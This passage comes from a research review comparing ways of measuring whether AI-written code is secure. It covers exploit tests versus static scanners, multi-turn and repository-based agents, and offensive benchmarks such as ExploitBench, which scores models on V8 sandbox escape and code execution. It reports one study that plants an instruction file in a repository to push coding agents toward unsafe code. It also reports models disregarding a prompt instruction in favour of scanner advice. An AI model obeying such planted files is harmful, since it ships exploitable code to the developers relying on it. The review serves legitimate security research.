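The oracles went through unusually careful checks. In all 145 tasks, the exploit works on the vulnerable version and fails on the patched one, and both versions pass the functional tests. For each task, a reviewer who had not seen the official patch wrote another secure version, and 143 of these passed. A program that refuses every request fails the functional tests in every task, after the team strengthened the tests for six of them. Experts who tried to exploit a sample of the generated programs by hand agreed with the oracles in 96% of cases.

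Six models attempted every task three times under each of 19 conditions, which differ mainly in what other code the model sees. This gave 49,590 programs, of which 28,984 passed the functional tests. Yu and colleagues then scanned those working programs with two static analysis tools, CodeQL and Joern. The setup favoured the scanners, because they ran queries written for the weakness type in question and an alarm counted only if it involved the newly written code.

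| | Exploit failed | Exploit succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Scan found nothing | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Scan raised an alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 |

The two verdicts conflict for 36.8% of the programs. Kappa is 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The exploit broke 87% of the programs that the scan flagged (precision 0.87). The scan missed 40% of the programs that the exploit broke (recall 0.60) and flagged 27% of those that resisted it.

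The counts allow a further calculation. The share of working programs that fell to the exploit, and the share that the scan flagged, are

$$\frac{8{,}778+13{,}167}{28{,}984}\approx 75.7\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1{,}901+13{,}167}{28{,}984}\approx 52.0\%$$

A tester using only the scanner would therefore have reported that about half of the working programs were vulnerable, although an attacker with a single known exploit could break three quarters of them. The tester would also have put the share of all 49,590 programs that were both correct and secure at 28% instead of 14%.

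The precision of 0.87 is also only modestly better than chance, because 76% of the working programs were exploitable and a scanner that raised alarms at random would have reached 0.76. An alarm raises the chance that a program is exploitable from 76% to 87%. A clean scan lowers it only to 63%, so it is a poor reason to trust one of these programs.

Every task comes from a place where human programmers had already made a security mistake, and about half of the repositories contain similar insecure code that the model may copy. The results therefore don't show that three quarters of all AI-written code is exploitable.

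The scanners did better on the projects' original code, missing 17% of the vulnerable versions and flagging 13% of the patched ones, compared with 40% and 27% for the models' code. One of the problems they missed in the models' code was an off-by-one bounds check. Such a check is in the expected place, and only running the program with the right input reveals the error.

The choice of oracle also affects which method looks best. Thirteen of the 19 conditions are methods of choosing which code to show the model, and Yu and colleagues ranked them by security under each oracle. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.56, on a scale from -1 (one ranking is the reverse of the other) to 1 (the rankings are identical). If we ignore ties, this means that about 17 of the 78 pairs of methods are in opposite order in the two rankings. Some of those reversals probably involve methods that are nearly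 tied, because correct-and-secure rates for the 13 methods only range from 11.5% to 18.1%, with margins of error of three or four points.

CodeGuarder, which gives the model general security advice, was among the methods the scan rated favourably. The team attributes this to scans rewarding code that merely contains defensive patterns. For example, one task used code from OpenEMR, a program for managing medical records, whose old version let any logged-in user change a patient's record. With CodeGuarder's advice, the models tended either to check that the user was logged in, which does not stop an attacker with an account, or to require administrator rights, which locks out the doctor in the functional tests. Only one of the 18 programs was both correct and secure.

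### How much a scan misses depends on the tasks

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compared two scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, with other ways of judging whether code is secure, on three sets of Python tasks. On SecEvalPlus, which has 140 tasks with functional and security tests, 62% to 87% of working programs failed a security test, depending on the model. The scanners flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs. Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no fixed pattern in the program's text, so a scanner that matches patterns can't detect them.

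On 84 Python tasks from BaxBench, the scanners flagged 32% of the exploitable applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models. The flags did not help identify exploitable applications, since 39% of the flagged applications were exploitable, compared with 41% of all the model's working applications.

Recall was much higher on RiskyPy, at 80% to 94%. RiskyPy's tasks were chosen because their solutions set off the scanners, and the scanners flagged most of the working programs, whether secure or not. The verdicts on RiskyPy are also less reliable than those from running an exploit, because they come from a language model. Two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed with each other on only 33.

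A scanner can thus catch anywhere from about 4% to 94% of insecure programs, depending largely on how the tasks were chosen. LLMSecEval is probably closer to the high end, because so many of its scenarios came from CodeQL's own documentation, so the SecEvalPlus figure should not be applied to it. But a low rate of findings on LLMSecEval is weak evidence about tasks not designed with a scanner in mind.

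Scanners also struggle with incomplete code. Peng and colleagues ran CyberSecEval's own detector on the 1,916 vulnerable samples in that benchmark, and it flagged only 562 of them. Many samples are fragments with syntax errors or missing dependencies. (The detector's 79% in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* concerns insecure code that human reviewers had identified.)

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) attacked only code that scanners had passed. They began with 1,355 Python files from three security datasets. Bandit and Semgrep found nothing in 654 of them. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, read each of these 654 files five times and list suspected weaknesses, and kept those that appeared in at least three readings. This left 235 files with suspected weaknesses. A second agent, built on the same model, wrote attacks for each suspected weakness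 and ran them in a container. It confirmed an exploitable weakness in 83 files and partly confirmed one in 12 more, for a total of 95, or 14.5% of the files the scanners had passed.

The 14.5% figure is much lower than CASE-Bench's 63% for working programs with a clean scan, and much of the gap comes from the studies' designs. CASE-Bench has a proven exploit for every task. In the other study, an agent had to find the weakness and devise the attack, and nobody attacked the 419 clean files that had raised no suspicion, so in that respect 14.5% is a lower bound.

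In other respects, the figure may be too high. RedCode, a dataset that contains deliberately risky code, supplied 88% of the confirmed weaknesses. SecurityEval, the only one of the three datasets built from ordinary coding tasks, supplied two weaknesses. The same model also proposed each weakness and judged whether the attack had worked, so it could confirm its own mistakes. Pourleyli and colleagues point out that every suspicion about weak random numbers was confirmed, and that the "attack" in these cases can simply show that the program uses an ordinary random number generator. The study is good evidence that exploitable code can pass two popular scanners, but it does not give a usable estimate of how often this happens in code from coding assistants.

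### Programs that look secure because they do not work

Wu and colleagues note that an agent that writes nothing passes every one of their security tests. Measuring security separately from function can also reverse a study's conclusion. The original evaluation of SafeCoder, a method of training models to write safer code, measured security on one set of tasks and function on another, and found much better security with no loss of function. Peng and colleagues tested the published SafeCoder model, based on CodeLlama 7B, on tasks that require both at once. The share of working programs fell from 31% to 15%, and the share that were both correct and secure fell from 14% to 7%, so the secure share of working programs rose only from 45% to 48%. The team suspects the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations, which tests of general programming would not reveal because they rarely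 involve such operations.

Lunghi and colleagues provide a clearer case. Their main experiment fed scanner alerts back to the models as they wrote code. Semgrep has a rule against servers that listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from any network. BaxBench's specifications require this address because the tests connect from outside the container. The prompt told the models to put the task ahead of the scanner's advice, but in 79 of 83 cases they followed the advice and removed the address. Usually, only programs inside the container could then reach the server, so both the functional tests and the exploits failed.

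The figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash show the effect on each measure.

| Method | Alarms from Semgrep | Fell to an exploit | Works | Works and resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 34.1% | 32.1% | 65.9% | 38.9% |
| Alerts during writing | 3.6% | 22.2% | 48.0% | 28.6% |
| Repeated repair with Bandit | 2.8% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Both forms of feedback appear to improve security, whether it is measured by static analysis alarms or by successful attacks. No exploit succeeded against the programs in the last row, because almost none of those programs work. Only the last two columns show that feedback made the results worse.

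Judging code with the same scanner that guided its writing is risky because it can exaggerate the benefit of the feedback. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs without alarms rose significantly in all 12 comparisons between a scanner-guided method and the baseline. The share that the benchmark's own oracle judged working and secure rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek.

Restricting the comparison to working programs avoids some of these errors but introduces another. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes BaxBench runs of 28 scenarios each, with and without a system that supplies the model with security requirements. With the system, the secure share of working programs rose from 65% to 86%, mostly because the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21. The number of programs that were both correct and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

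In the same runs, a program could count as secure without a finished security test. The study treats a program as correct and secure if it works and no exploit succeeds. In the run without added requirements, five of the 28 programs had no security assessment. Exploits succeeded against 39% of the other 23, or nine programs, leaving 14. Yet 17 programs count as correct and secure, so by this arithmetic at least three of them were never assessed for security. CASE-Bench avoids this problem by counting a program as secure only if the exploit ran to completion, and by repeating runs that fail for technical reasons.

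### What a failed attack leaves open

To estimate how much a single exploit can miss, Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of the exploit for each of 40 tasks, for example by encoding the hostile input differently. The variants broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original. If the same rate held for all 145 tasks, the share of exploitable programs would rise from about 76% to 77%, so the original exploits were fairly thorough for this one vulnerability.

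GPT-5's exploits for BaxBench had a much larger effect, more than doubling the number of programs found to be insecure, probably because they tested for different vulnerabilities as well as different ways to exploit the same one. CASE-Bench tests each program for only one historical vulnerability, so a program it labels secure may still contain others.

There is no agreed point at which a set of attacks is complete. In the AutoBaxBuilder study, agreement among reviewers was low on whether the exploits for a scenario covered enough. A scanner has a modest advantage here because it applies all its rules to every program, including rules for weaknesses that the task's writer never considered.

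Exploits can also raise false alarms, although testers often say they don't. Von Arx and colleagues found that resource-exhaustion exploits, which try to overload a server, were often spurious in both BaxBench and their own set. These exploits penalise a program for not limiting the volume of requests or data when the specification sets no limit. The team left this type of weakness out of its main results.

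Some tests that appear to run attacks actually inspect the program's source code. The Last Secure Code Benchmark took many of its scenarios from an existing collection, CVE-Factory. Tests in that collection often searched the source code for certain strings, so a program could sometimes pass a security test by including the right comment. Wu and colleagues rewrote the tests so that each one attacks the running program. To check that comments no longer affect the result, they also paste the lines of the official fix into the vulnerable code as comments and require that code to fail the test.

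## The same coding task in one prompt, over several turns and inside a repository

The oracle comparisons evaluated the same set of programs in several ways. Other experiments keep the coding task and the tests the same but change how the model works. The model may get the request in stages, or work as an agent that can search a repository, run programs and revise its code.

### One request split over three turns

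In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) present MT-Sec, a benchmark of conversations made from single prompts. They started with 792 prompts, about half from BaxBench and half from SecCodePLT, a set of short Python tasks with security tests. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt as three different three-turn conversations, 2,376 in total. Every conversation ends up asking for the same program as the original prompt, so the original functional and security tests still apply. Three security experts checked whether the conversations contained everything the tests require. At least two of them accepted 93% of the conversations, and the team rewrote the rest by hand.

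One task is to write a function that runs a system command chosen by the user, with arguments. In the *expansion* conversation, the user first asks for commands without arguments, then with one argument, then with any number. In the *editing* conversation, the user asks for one fixed command, then in the third turn asks for the function to accept any command instead. In the *refactoring* conversation, the user describes the full function at the start and later asks the model to reorganise the code into smaller functions.

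Rawal and colleagues tested 32 models, all from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't indicate how current models would perform. Claude Opus 4 had the highest average score across the three types of conversation. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Claude Opus 4 | Correct and secure | Correct but insecure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 51.9% | 12.7% | 80% |
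| Expansion | 30.8% | 14.7% | 68% |
| Editing | 41.7% | 13.5% | 76% |
| Refactoring | 47.7% | 11.1% | 81% |
| Average of the three | 40.0% | 13.1% | 75% |

The paper's headline figure is a 20% to 27% drop in correct-and-secure code, which for the leading models is a relative drop. Opus 4, for example, lost 11.9 percentage points, or 23% of its original 51.9%.

Most of Opus 4's 11.9-point drop comes from producing fewer working programs. The share of working programs fell from 64.6% to about 53%, while the share of correct but insecure programs barely changed. If 80% of the working programs had still been secure, Opus 4 would have lost about 9 of the 11.9 points. Security did get worse in expansion, where the secure share of working programs fell to 68%, but not in refactoring, where the first turn contains the whole task.

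Rawal and colleagues used the SecCodePLT half of the benchmark to test whether longer inputs alone lower models' scores. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 57% with single prompts and 39% in expansion conversations. It scored 58% when the team replaced the first two turns with unrelated tasks, so the length of the conversation did not lower its score by itself. It scored 52% when they pasted the three expansion requests into one long prompt. About 5 of the 18 lost points therefore come from the more roundabout request, and the other 13 from answering it in stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash show the same pattern.

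Some of those 13 points may come from the scoring method. In expansion, the tester joins the code from all three turns before running it, so leftover code from an early turn could break a program whose final version was fine. But this can't explain o4-mini's fall to 48% in the editing conversations, where the tester doesn't join code from different turns.

In one editing conversation, Qwen3 8B, a small open model, failed a security requirement that it met when given the whole task in one prompt. The user wanted a function that signs messages with SHA-256, a secure hashing algorithm. In the third turn, the user asked for a version that accepts the name of an algorithm and repeated that the function must reject insecure ones. Qwen3 8B listed insecure algorithms as supported and never checked for them. Some models also refused requests in conversations, with Claude Sonnet 4 declining 2.7%, although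 no model declined any of the equivalent single prompts.

Security advice recovered only part of the loss in conversations. Across both halves of the benchmark, o4-mini's rate in expansion rose from 31% to 36% when the last turn included advice about the relevant weakness, still far below its 49% for single prompts without advice. Repeating the advice in every turn gave only 32%, and in one example the repetition led o4-mini to rewrite code that was already correct.

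Interaction had a very different effect when the model received useful feedback. In a small follow-up on SecCodePLT tasks, OpenAI's o3 worked in Aider, an open-source coding scaffold, where it could run the benchmark's own tests and retry. In expansion, its correct-and-secure rate rose from 38% to 78% after one retry and 93% after up to three. With single prompts, 89% of programs worked at the start and the final correct-and-secure rate was 99%, so programs that worked but were insecure must have become secure. The feedback therefore evidently covered security. This measures security capability, since the model learns from the tests what is wrong. A developer who never mentions security will not usually have such tests.

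### What agents read in a repository

Agents in a repository get feedback, but mostly about whether the code builds and runs. The best evidence on how this feedback affects security comes from CASE-Bench, where models fill in missing code where vulnerabilities once occurred. In most conditions, the model answers once, using project code selected by a retrieval method. Yu and colleagues also gave all 145 tasks to two coding agents, SWE-agent and Claude Code, which could search and run the project for up to 50 steps but change only the missing code.

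| Model | How it worked | Works | Works and resists the exploit | Saw the relevant safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One answer, best retrieval method | 66.9% | 17.9% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent | 69.7% | 16.6% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 74.0% | 18.4% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | One answer, best retrieval method | 68.3% | 17.0% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-agent | 71.0% | 16.1% | 27% |

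The agents wrote working code 2.7 to 7.1 points more often than the same model did in one answer, but their correct-and-secure rates differed by only -1.3 to +0.5 points. The first and third rows are especially comparable because the best retrieval method for Sonnet 4.5 already uses Claude Code's own search tools to choose the code. In the third row, Claude Code adds the chance to keep exploring, run things and revise. This raised the rate of working code by 7.1 points, but 6.6 of those points were exploitable code. The study could have missed a modest change in security, because even its main comparisons, which use more data, could reliably detect only differences of about 5.6 points or more.

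The GIF task from libjpeg-turbo suggests why code worked more often but security did not improve. The danger in this task is an image of zero width, which other image readers in the library reject, including the one for Targa, an older format. Four retrieval methods retrieved code without that check, and GPT-5.4's program failed on the malicious GIF every time. A fifth method, which looks for similar code, happened to retrieve the Targa reader. GPT-5.4 copied its check, and the program was secure every time.

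An agent could find the Targa reader by itself, but the task is about GIFs and dimensions, so it would naturally search for those. Yu and colleagues found that 71% of the agents' searches named something functional, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept. The agents read 16 to 26 times as much of the repository as a retrieval method would supply, yet saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. In tasks where the repository also contained insecure code of the same kind, they saw that code in 43% to 51% of runs.

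Runs were secure 34.5% of the time when the agent saw and used the safeguard, and 12.7% of the time when it never saw it. This is only a correlation, since tasks where the safeguard is easy to find may also be easier in other ways. The fixed-prompt conditions tested causation by varying the code in the prompt. Removing one type of safeguard from prompts that contained the relevant safeguards lowered the correct-and-secure rate by 3.9 to 8.1 points, and replacing it with irrelevant code of the same length had nearly the same effect. Adding one insecure example while leaving the safeguards in place raised the rate of working but exploitable code by 6.3 points, compared with 0.6 points for adding irrelevant code instead.

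Adding more context to a prompt therefore does not make up for leaving out the relevant context. When Yu and colleagues filled the prompt with about 118,000 tokens of the repository, the share of programs that worked rose by 4 percentage points, but the share that were both correct and secure fell by half a percentage point.

In 41% of the runs where an agent saw the safeguard, the agent still did not use it, and only 15.8% of those runs were secure. In the OpenEMR task, where any logged-in user could change a patient's record, models given the project's permission rule directly wrote a secure program in 12 of 18 attempts. In four others, the program did check the permission, but only after processing the request.

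### Insecure code as a template

CASE-Bench's models are now a generation or more old. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* tests copying more directly, with newer agents including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It uses 20 places in real C and C++ projects where code is missing, each at the site of a known memory bug. The researchers made two versions of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere contains the necessary check and one in which it does not. The request and the missing code are the same in both.

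The agents wrote secure code far less often when the similar code was insecure. Across five models, the success rate dropped by an average of 35 percentage points, and by at least 25 points for each model. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%. An attempt counted as a success if the project built and a known malicious input no longer crashed it. There were no functional tests, so incomplete code could pass, but this applies equally to both versions and is unlikely to explain the difference.

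This effect is much larger than the 6.3 points from adding an insecure example in CASE-Bench, probably because Yu and colleagues left the safeguards in the prompt, which gave the model both a good example and a bad one. Here the researchers removed checks from similar code, or added them, so that the agent got mostly bad examples or mostly good ones. They also picked tasks where the project contained closely similar code, so the effect of a typical gap in a typical repository would probably be smaller.

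In a second experiment from the same study, agents wrote 96 web applications, either in an empty project or alongside up to five finished, unrelated applications. Compared with the empty project, the correct-and-secure rate fell by an average of 3.4 points when the neighbouring applications were insecure and rose by 4.4 points when they were secure. A repository can therefore make an agent's code more or less secure, but the effect is modest when the agent has no need to read the other code.

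Instructions changed how much the agents copied. Telling them to follow the existing code style increased both the harm from insecure neighbours and the benefit from secure ones. GLM 5.3's loss with insecure neighbours rose from 4.5 to 9 points. Compared with that instruction, a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced both the harm and the benefit. The agents seem to have become warier of the other applications in general, without getting better at telling which ones were safe.

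The agents often knew enough to write more secure code. When the researchers asked the agents to review vulnerable code they had just written for the C and C++ tasks, the agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases on average. This shows directly that a model's default tendency can differ from its security capability, even on the same piece of code.

Wu and colleagues instead vary how much existing code is left. The Last Secure Code Benchmark presents each of its 150 vulnerabilities as three tasks: fill in the affected functions (155 lines to replace on average), write the affected files (1,782 lines), or rebuild a larger part of the source tree (4,120 lines). All six models wrote working code less often as the task grew, but their correct-and-secure rates stayed level or rose from the smallest task to the largest. GPT-5.6 Sol's correct-and-secure rate rose most, to nearly a third on the largest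 tasks.

Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling in missing code tends to recreate what the surrounding code was built for, including the flaw, while an agent starting from scratch chooses its own design. The copying experiment fits this explanation, but the requests also differ, since the smallest tasks come with the most detailed descriptions. Models can also remember the deleted code. In an audit of 120 failed attempts, security experts found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the project's published code from memory, including the vulnerability. A model may also avoid a flaw by luck. Even the best model secured all three versions of a task for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities.

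Longer runs did not help. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns per task and had the highest correct-and-secure rate. For most models, secure solutions took about as many turns as working but vulnerable ones, so the models were probably not using the extra turns to improve security.

### The same model in different scaffolds

An agent in a repository differs from a model given a single prompt in at least two ways: it has a repository to read and a scaffold to work in. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) removes the repository by starting agents in an empty folder. Its 307 tasks are plain-language descriptions of small programs, each with functional and security tests. A small language model, GPT-5 nano, reads a record of each test run and judges whether the attack succeeded. Its verdicts matched human labels well (F1 of 0.90, where 1 is perfect).

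| Correct-and-secure rate | Python | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one answer | 14.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 24.3% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenHands | 9.5% | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one answer | 10.2% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 4.9% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

The first three rows do not show whether a scaffold helps, because the single answers come from GPT-5 and the agents run the newer GPT-5.4, which could account for Codex's entire lead over GPT-5. The second and third rows use the same model, and Codex did better than OpenHands in every language, by a factor of two and a half in Python. Opus 4.7 is the only model in the table tested both with and without a scaffold, and it did worse with Claude Code in all three languages.

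Patir and colleagues found that more than half of OpenHands' actions were habits suited to an existing project, such as listing folders and looking for instruction files, which are pointless in an empty folder. The agents also wrote their own tests and stopped once those passed, so they never revised an incomplete defence that satisfied their tests.

The tasks may explain part of the gap. Patir and colleagues examined 15 functional failures and found that in 14 the program returned its result in an unexpected form, for example by wrapping it in extra JSON or by running as a command-line tool when the tests expected a server. By design, the task descriptions don't specify these details. A scaffold that leads a model to choose a different interface would lower its score without making its code worse in practice. The researchers rightly limit their conclusion to tasks without a repository, tests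 or human feedback.

MT-Sec also compares GPT-5 alone with GPT-5 in three scaffolds. With single prompts, the correct-and-secure rate hardly changed, from 51.4% alone to between 50.1% and 53.0% in a scaffold, but the share of working but insecure programs rose from 10.9% to between 14.8% and 18.0%. In expansion conversations, the correct-and-secure rate fell from 35% alone to between 26% and 29% in the scaffolds.

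Some of that loss has little to do with programming ability. Aider can have a model rewrite the whole file or replace particular passages. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, switching from replacements to whole files raised the correct-and-secure rate in expansion from 7% to 32%, because the model often failed to produce replacements that Aider could apply. Rawal and colleagues also approved every action automatically, although Aider is designed for a person to step in when something looks wrong.

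The way a model delivers its changes can affect security even without a scaffold. When six models had to send only their changes in the second and third turns of editing conversations, all six wrote correct and secure code less often and working but insecure code more often. For o4-mini, the rate of correct and secure code fell from 48% to 38%, while the rate of working but insecure code rose from 15% to 19%.

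### Repository benchmarks with no single-prompt comparison

Several well-known benchmarks test agents on realistic repository tasks but do not give the same tasks to the same models as single prompts. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests from open-source projects for which a human programmer's implementation turned out to be vulnerable. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent wrote correct solutions for 57% of them, but only 11.8% were secure. Adding hints about the vulnerability to the request did not solve the problem.

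*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recreates the situation in which a programmer first introduced a vulnerability. Benchmarks usually start from the version just before the vulnerability was fixed, which may be years later. Chen and colleagues searched each project's history for the change that introduced the vulnerability, and confirmed it by running an exploit that worked after the change and failed before it. The agent gets the project as it stood before that change and a description of what the programmer was trying to add. Of 4,993 vulnerabilities, 105 passed this and later checks, all of them memory errors in C and C++.

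The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent, produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks. The secure label is fairly strict because it excludes any program that triggers a new warning from the scanner Semgrep, and about half of the warnings the team checked by hand were harmless.

Chen and colleagues present the benchmark as a fair comparison between agents and humans. It shows whether agents repeat particular human mistakes, but it can't show whether agents or humans make more of them. By design, all 105 tasks are ones in which the human programmer introduced a vulnerability, so an agent can't do worse than the human.

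Results also vary with the scaffold. Averaged over five models, the correct-and-secure rate was 14.3% in SWE-agent, 13.9% in OpenHands and 6.7% in Aider. Aider tended to load too many files at once. In one case it tried to open 13 files, exceeded the model's input limit and returned nothing. The same model solved that task securely in the other two scaffolds.

*SecRepoBench* (2025) is closer in form to CASE-Bench. In each of its 318 tasks, an agent fills a gap in one of 27 C and C++ repositories, and the benchmark scores the result with the project's own unit tests and an input that used to crash the program. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) ran 36 of these tasks with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code. They tested whether an attacker could make agents write unsafe code by planting in the repository an instruction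 file that presents defensive checks as bad engineering. Between 80% and 92% of the programs passed the unit tests, with or without the file. With the file, the share of secure programs changed by between -8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction.

The file may have had some effect, since with 36 tasks and one attempt at each, a change of fewer than six tasks (about 17 points) could be due to chance. But an effect as large as the 35 points from insecure example code would probably have shown up, so these agents may be influenced more by the code around them than by written advice. Single attempts are also noisy. In about one in seven pairs of attempts at the same task, only one of the two programs was secure, and in exactly half of those pairs, the secure one was written without the file.

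Without a single-prompt arm, we cannot tell how much of a score like SusVibes' 11.8% is due to the agent's way of working. The matched experiments point to three separate effects. Splitting a request over several turns mainly makes the code less likely to work, while letting the model run and revise its code makes it more likely to work, with little sign of a change in security. The repository can make the code much more or much less secure, depending on which examples and safeguards the agent reads. The scaffold can more than double a model's correct-and-secure rate or halve it, sometimes because of details such as how it applies edits. SusVibes' figure may reflect all three effects, as well as the choice of tasks on which a human had already failed. Comparing it with a BaxBench score would not separate them, because the tasks differ too. A better check would be to record which files the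 agent read, give the same model those files and the feature request in one prompt, and run the same tests on its answer.

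## Interactive tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities

A coding agent is told at the start what to build, but an agent trying to break into a system usually has much less information. It has to explore the system, guess where a weakness might be, test the guess, recover when the test fails, and often use what it gained on one machine to reach the next. A fixed prompt can ask a model to describe these steps, but it gives no feedback when a guess is wrong, so the answer doesn't show whether the model could have carried them out.

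Testers can separate some of these skills by varying how much the agent knows. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. At the lowest of three hint levels, the agent gets only the application's address. At the middle level it also learns which pages are vulnerable, and at the highest it also learns the type of weakness on each page. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working in the coding scaffold Codex, solved 16.1% of the tasks without hints and 33.0% with more concrete hints. Not knowing where to look therefore explains many of the failures, but the agent still failed on two thirds of the tasks after learning where the weaknesses were. A fixed prompt that gives a model a vulnerable function to diagnose does not test exploration.

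Researchers have built interactive attack environments at three scales: small puzzles, single pieces of real software, and whole networks.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

Cybench and NYU CTF Bench, both from 2024, are early examples of capture-the-flag tests for language models. In a task such as Cybench's MOTP, the agent gets a description of the puzzle, a shell with security tools and a limited budget, and has to recover the flag. Cybench divides its tasks into subtasks, so an agent that doesn't recover the flag can still get partial credit.

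The flag makes success easy to check because nobody has to judge the quality of the attack. The designer puts the flag where an agent should be able to reach it only by exploiting the weakness, although agents sometimes find other routes. However, each puzzle tests only a few skills on a small system designed to be solvable.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has its own set of 96 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lowest level as suited to people with some technical background but little knowledge of security. The highest level corresponds to ten or more years of experience.

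No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, succeeded 73% of the time. The model had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In a later AISI comparison reported by gentic.news, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on expert tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. Mythos Preview's score differed by about four points between the two reports, so GPT-5.5's lead of about three points means little.

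### Real vulnerabilities in real software

CyberGym replaces the puzzles with 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. An agent succeeds by producing a crash that the official fix prevents.

Lee and Brumley (2026) point out in *ExploitBench* that a crash is only an early stage of an attack. Some bugs only crash a program, while others let an attacker run code of their choice inside it. A benchmark that gives full marks for a crash can't distinguish an agent that only crashes the program from one that can take it over.

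ExploitBench measures how far an agent gets toward a full working exploit, using 41 bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and Node.js. V8 is known to be hard to exploit, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who turns one of these bugs into a full working exploit. The tests keep all of V8's usual protections on.

The agent gets V8's source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, but no example of an attack. It can run shell commands, rebuild V8, use a debugger and submit files for grading any number of times. It is limited to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose to limit turns because a time limit would penalise models whose providers respond slowly, and a spending limit would penalise expensive models.

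ExploitBench gives the agent the patch, which shows where the bug is, so it measures how well the agent can exploit a known bug and reveals little about how well it can find new ones.

The score records 16 flags in five stages. Each flag is a capability that the agent has demonstrated, not a hidden string to find.

| Stage | What the agent must demonstrate | Flags | How the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
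| Reach the code | Its input runs the code that the patch changed | 2 | Records which lines ran |
| Trigger the bug | Its input makes the vulnerable version misbehave, but not the fixed one | 3 | Runs both versions and compares them |
| Control inside the sandbox | It can read or alter V8's own area of memory | 4 | Random challenges |
| Control outside the sandbox | It can locate, read or alter memory elsewhere in the program | 5 | Random challenges |
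| Takeover | It can redirect the program and run its own code | 2 | Random target and random value |

The sandbox is a barrier meant to confine any damage to V8's own area of memory, so getting past it is a major step.

Fixed rules decide every flag, with no human or language model acting as judge. To check whether an agent can read memory, for instance, the grader stores a random number, has the agent's program read it and compares the answer. The program must pass three rounds with different random values, so an answer that was right once by luck, or that the agent copied from an earlier run, will fail. The grader runs submissions on its own copies of V8, so any changes the agent makes to its working copy don't affect the result.

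After each submission, the agent learns which flags it has earned but not why it missed the others. It keeps the flags it earns, so it can develop the parts of an exploit separately. An exploit must pass all three rounds, so one that works only some of the time gets no credit. Lee and Brumley accept this drawback in exchange for a reliable verdict. A larger drawback is that much of the grader is specific to V8, so testers would need to design new checks for another target.

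The table below shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts with the standard scaffold. It omits the first stage, reaching the patched code, because every model did that on nearly every bug.

| Model | Triggered the bug | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
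| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 triggered 27 bugs and Mythos Preview triggered 37, but at the benchmark's last stage GPT-5.5 succeeded on none and Mythos Preview on 18. If the benchmark had stopped at triggering the bug, GPT-5.5 would have looked only somewhat weaker. A crash-only benchmark would also do badly on bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler, which usually make the engine generate wrong code without crashing.

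The figure of 18 counts the bugs for which at least one of three attempts succeeded. For the median bug among them, two of the three attempts succeeded, so a single attempt at a bug from the full set would succeed roughly 30% of the time, compared with the 44% that the table implies.

The weaker models don't seem to have failed for lack of turns, because their runs stalled with widely varying amounts of the budget left. The scaffold made some difference. Lee and Brumley added reminders, such as one to submit something for grading after 50 turns without a submission. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8 instead of 16, though many more of its runs also ended early because of technical failures. In Codex, GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one bug, which it never did in the standard scaffold. These effects are small compared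 with the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

### Cyber ranges

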